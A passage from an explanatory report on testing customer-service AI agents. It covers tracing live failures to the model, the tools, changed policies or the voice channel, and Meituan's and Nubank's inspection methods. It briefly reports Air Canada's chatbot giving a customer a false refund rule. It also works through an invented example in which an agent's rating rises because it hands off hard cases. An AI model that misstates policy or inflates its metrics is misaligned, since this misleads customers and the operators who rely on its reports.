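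An operator could fill this gap by running the seven tasks on every version of its own agent and following the five steps above. It should decide beforehand which score it expects to match the live results, because with seven unrelated scores and a 5% threshold for each, there is about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) that at least one will look significant by luck.

The operator should also choose a live measure close to the task. Satisfaction depends on the wording of the reply, the wait, and above all whether the customer gets the refund, so a better score on Scenario Route might have no visible effect on it. Staff can check routing more directly by reading a random sample of live conversations from each version and counting how many the agent sent to the wrong workflow. If the version that scores higher on Scenario Route doesn't make fewer of these errors, there is little reason to expect its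 higher score to mean happier merchants.

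## Finding the causes when live results differ from the test

Suppose a shop's agent settles 90% of missing-parcel cases correctly before release, but staff who review real conversations find that it settles only 75%. The model may be at fault. So may the order lookup, a refund rule that changed last week, or a move from chat to the telephone. The table starts with faults that may still be harming customers and that a team can often find in its logs within hours:

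| Order | Possible cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fault in a tool, the harness or a written procedure | A sudden fall, often for the control too; errors or timeouts in the logs | Replay failed conversations, changing one part at a time |
| 2 | A changed rule | Failures on one type of request, starting on a particular date | Mark the same conversations under the old and new policies |
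| 3 | A changed channel | Wrong names and order numbers on calls but not in chat | Run the same tasks in text and in speech |
| 4 | A live measure that moved for another reason | Ratings change, but the share of correct outcomes doesn't | Compare with the control by request type, and include customers the agent handed off |

If none of these explains the gap, the team should check whether the test's mix of requests was different or its simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. If the agent keeps failing with the right policy, working tools and a realistic request, the model is probably the cause.

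These checks depend on good records. Nubank logs the inputs, outputs, delays and errors of every tool call. It also versions the agent's instructions, procedures, reply templates and tool descriptions separately, so a team can roll back one without changing the others.

### Faults outside the model

The self-service rate of Nubank's product-explanation agent fell by 1.5 points while customer satisfaction rose. Gupta and colleagues trace the drop to temporary failures in requests to the language model. A team that looked only at the rate might have needlessly rewritten the agent's instructions.

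Meituan looks for such faults by inspecting live conversations around the clock:

1. A screening model ranks the conversations by the strength of the evidence that something went wrong.
2. An analysis model examines the most suspicious ones, along with some borderline, low-ranked and rare ones, so that new kinds of failure can surface.
3. A separate reviewer challenges each analysis against the company's policy.
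4. An attribution step looks for the cause of each confirmed failure.

An outside model does this work, so the in-house model never judges its own conversations. The inspectors don't see which version served the customer or what score it received. A low rating or a request for a human can suggest a fault but doesn't prove one.

The attribution step separates five causes:

| Cause | Evidence | Response |
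|---|---|---|
| The model | The error recurs with the same input and working tools | Train the model on a corrected decision |
| The procedure or instructions | The text is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Rewrite the text |
| A tool, the harness or the routing | Data has the wrong format, or a request goes to the wrong place | Repair the software |
| The inspection | The evidence doesn't support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | Discard the verdict and recalibrate the inspection |
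| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Restore the service, without counting the case for or against the model |

Without this separation, training could teach the model to work around a broken tool. Jiang and colleagues also warn against blaming a procedure just because it changed shortly before the failure. Where possible, they replay the case and vary the model, the written instructions and the software independently.

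Suppose an agent wrongly refuses a refund in all ten replays of a missing-parcel conversation. It still refuses in all ten with a different model, and in nine with a clearer procedure. When the tester repairs the lookup so that it returns the time of the courier's scan, the agent correctly grants the refund in nine replays, so the lookup is the likely cause. If the agent improves only when the tester changes both the lookup and the procedure, the case has two causes. Meituan has a label for such cases and another for unknown causes.

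When a conversation contains several errors, Meituan treats the earliest one as the cause. If a tool failed first, the company repairs the tool and doesn't train on the model's later mistakes, because the model was working from bad information.

Jiang and colleagues don't publish the share of failures due to each cause, or how often the attribution is right. Meituan trained its latest version on 280 corrected model errors, but we can't calculate what share of failures were model errors without knowing how many it attributed to other causes.

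Two refund conversations from Saudi Arabia show why the inspection needs the tool results as well as the dialogue. In one, a customer had cancelled an order because the driver was late, and wanted her money back. The agent never gave a refund status, and the card on her screen showed an order from another restaurant. From the dialogue alone, this looked like a failure. But the lookup had returned no order number, and in that case the procedure only allows the agent to ask the customer to pick the order. The card was an automatic suggestion that she had not yet confirmed. The reviewer rejected the first analysis, then accepted a revised one that found the agent had behaved correctly. To have fewer conversations like this, Meituan would have to change the order picker or the procedure, because a model retrained to guess the order would break the rules.

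In the other conversation, about a dessert order, the agent kept returning to an older order from the wrong restaurant. The inspection confirmed a failure, but the lookup had returned the old order three times, including after the customer's correction, so the wrong card came partly from the software. Jiang and colleagues leave it to the attribution step to divide the blame and don't report the result. Replaying the conversation with a lookup that no longer returns the old order could settle it. If the agent then asks the customer to choose an order, the lookup is what needs fixing, but if it still reports on the old order, the model needs correcting too.

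The inspections took 26 and 18.5 minutes, so a company can't easily examine every conversation this closely. Meituan divides only the confirmed failures by all the conversations in the period, so its live failure rate is probably too low and could rise because the inspectors got better at finding faults.

Running a second model as a control helps narrow the search. Meituan applies each harness change to its own model and to GPT-5.4 at the same time, so a defect in the shared software should hurt both. If only one gets worse, the team can start by checking what the two don't share, such as the model or the servers that run it.

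### Rules that changed after the test

Suppose the shop shortens its waiting period for missing parcels from 48 hours to 24 on November 1. A customer writes 30 hours after the courier's scan. "Please wait" is the right answer in October and the wrong one in November. Two agents might respond like this:

| Agent | Given the 48-hour policy | Given the 24-hour policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy it is given | Waits | Refunds |
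| Has learned the old rule by heart | Waits | Waits |

Both agents pass October's test. In November the second fails real customers, but it will still get full marks if nobody updates the test. The first agent, which is given the new policy, will appear to have got worse because it is marked against the old answer.

When a policy has changed, the team can look for the cause by grading the failed conversations under both the old and new versions. If the agent's decisions were right under the old rule and wrong under the new one, either the agent isn't following the new text or it never received it, and the harness log shows which. If the decisions were right under the new rule, the reference answers are out of date. This only works if the company stores the policy version with every conversation.

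Meituan judges each live failure against the policy in force at the time and rebuilds its simulated test whenever the policy changes. Scores from the old and new tests aren't comparable, since the new cases may be harder. A team can check whether its agent has improved by running the previous agent on the new test as well.

Meituan used one frozen test for six versions that served customers at different times between July and October, so the date of the policy behind the test cases matters. Jiang and colleagues don't give that date. If the policy came from October, the first version's offline score reflects October's rules while its live result reflects the summer's, which could explain part of the mismatch between the two.

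Meituan also trains on failures from several policy versions, correcting each one under the version it came from, so that the model learns to follow the policy it is given. Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured whether this works. They propose testing each candidate under several versions of the policy, as the two-column table does for a single rule. A shop could start with the rules it changes most often.

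### From chat to the telephone

An agent that works well in chat may do much worse on the phone. *τ-Voice* tests this with 278 shop, airline and telephone-support tasks from τ²-bench, with the conversations spoken instead of typed. The simulated caller and the agent can talk at the same time. In the clean condition, callers have American accents and don't interrupt, and there is no background noise. The realistic condition adds varied accents, street noise, dropouts, coughs and interruptions.

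| System | Text | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | | |
| xAI's voice agent | | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's voice agent | | 49% | 35% |
| Google's voice agent | | 31% | 26% |

The voice agents use different models from the text agents, so the channel alone doesn't explain the fall from 85%. On the telephone-support tasks, xAI's agent completed 58% by voice with clean audio, while GPT-4.1 completed 34% in text. A company can separate the effects of the model and the channel by keeping its text model and adding speech recognition for input and a synthetic voice for output. The benchmark supports such systems, but Sierra has not yet published a comparison.

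The fall from clean to realistic audio is better evidence about the channel, because the model stays the same. On the 114 shop tasks, the researchers also added each difficulty separately:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and stray sounds added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
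| All of them | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents hurt xAI's agent most, while interruptions and stray sounds hurt Google's. An operator that averaged results across the three agents would fix the wrong problem for at least one of them. With 114 tasks, differences of four or five points could easily be due to chance, including xAI's apparent gain from interruptions. The accents also came from synthetic voices, so the size of their effect on real callers is uncertain.

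Two raters looked for the first serious error in each of 91 failed calls, all on tasks that agents had usually completed under easier conditions. The simulated caller caused the error in 14 calls. Among the agents' errors, 29 were mistakes of logic and 26 were mistakes in hearing the caller. Many calls failed at the identity check because the agent got a name or an email address wrong, even after the caller had spelled it out. A text-based perception test such as Intent Recognition can't reveal this weakness because the agent reads the customer's words instead of hearing them.

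Operators can test separately whether an agent hears exact values correctly, such as phone numbers and file paths, because the average error rate over all words is a poor guide. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (FLybot1050, Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compares two speech recognisers that each got about 10% of words wrong. One preserved 87.3% of exact values and the other 78.8%. For a shop that finds orders by number, accuracy on exact values matters more than the overall error rate. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a harder version with 200 tasks, in which the agent phones a customer to collect one missing value and can ask for a spelling or read the value back. It gets credit only if the value is right in an ordinary call, on a noisy line and with heavily distorted speech.

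A team diagnosing failed calls should listen to the recordings. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* warns that transcripts can alter or omit words. If a transcript contains the wrong order number, a reader may conclude that the customer gave the wrong number and the agent handled it correctly.

Voice agents have improved quickly since the *τ-Voice* paper. Sierra reports on its web page for the benchmark that the best score rose from 30%, for an OpenAI model released in August 2025, to 67%, for an xAI model released in April 2026. Sierra credits the latest 29-point gain to a voice model that reasons before it acts. This suggests that much of the original gap came from weaker models rather than sound quality.

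Phonic 1.1 now leads Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* with 82.8%. That score can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 85% in text, because the leaderboard has moved to a second version of the test, with 150 tasks, a newer model playing the caller and only two caller voices. Artificial Analysis says scores from the two versions aren't comparable. An operator still has to run its own tasks in both text and voice to find out how much moving to the telephone would lower its agent's score.

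### Live measures that move for other reasons

Jiang and colleagues decided against training their model directly on customer ratings. Most customers never leave one, and those who do may be rating the courier, the refund policy or the food.

A change in which customers leave ratings can change the measured satisfaction rate even if the service stays the same. Suppose 1,700 of 2,000 customers are satisfied, or 85%. If 5% of the satisfied customers and 15% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the company receives 85 good ratings and 45 bad ones, so the measured rate is 65%. If the company then moves the rating request to the screen that confirms a refund, and the response rate doubles to 10% among satisfied customers but stays at 15% among dissatisfied ones, the measured rate rises to 79%. The company should compare response rates as well as ratings, and keep the request the same for both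 versions of the agent.

A control accounts for late couriers, but not always for staff shortages. If the new version hands off more conversations to staff, customers using either version may wait longer for a person. The gap between the versions could then stay the same while service gets worse for both groups.

Handing hard cases to staff, which raises an agent's ratings, can also hide a decline in the agent. In this invented example, the new version is slightly worse at easy cases and no better at hard ones, but it hands off 150 of the 200 hard cases:

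| 1,000 customers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases the agent keeps | 800, of which 90% satisfied | 800, of which 88% satisfied |
| Hard cases the agent keeps | 200, of which 40% satisfied | 50, of which 40% satisfied |
| Satisfaction with the agent | 80.0% | 85.2% |
| Customers served without staff | 100% | 85% |
| Satisfaction among all customers, if staff satisfy 60% of those handed off | 80.0% | 81.4% |

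The agent's rating rises by 5.2 points, but satisfaction across the whole service rises by only 1.4, and staff have 150 more cases to handle. Nubank measures satisfaction separately for the agent's customers and the staff's customers, which is useful for comparing the two. To detect this effect, a company also needs the combined figure and one for each type of request, which would show the fall in easy cases.

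The extra handoffs may still be right. Staff can check this by reading a sample and counting how many the policy reserves for human staff. If the agent should have settled most of them, the company has found a fault that the higher rating masked.

### Three deployments that went wrong

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a death in the family, that travellers could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the answer and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Days later, the news site Ars Technica could no longer find the chatbot on the airline's website.

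A tester could have caught this with a stage test, by asking whether a customer can claim the discount after travelling and checking the reply against the current policy. Text similarity would be a poor way to score the reply, because the right and wrong answers could differ by a single word.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was paying overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted that it had misjudged its need for staff.

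The error was in the staffing forecast, so no test of perception, planning or action would have prevented this. A bot can correctly handle every call it receives while total calls rise for another reason. The bank needed to track the calls that reached staff, including repeat calls, for long enough to rule out a temporary dip.

The payments company Klarna had good average results from its AI assistant before it went back to recruiting people for customer service. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach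 a person.

Klarna did not publish enough detail to show which conversations went badly. Stage tests might have found wrong answers or badly chosen procedures, but a test made up mostly of simple questions could have produced the same reassuring average. Separate results for disputes and other difficult requests would have been more informative, as would a check on whether customers who needed a person could reach one. Klarna kept the assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 agents.
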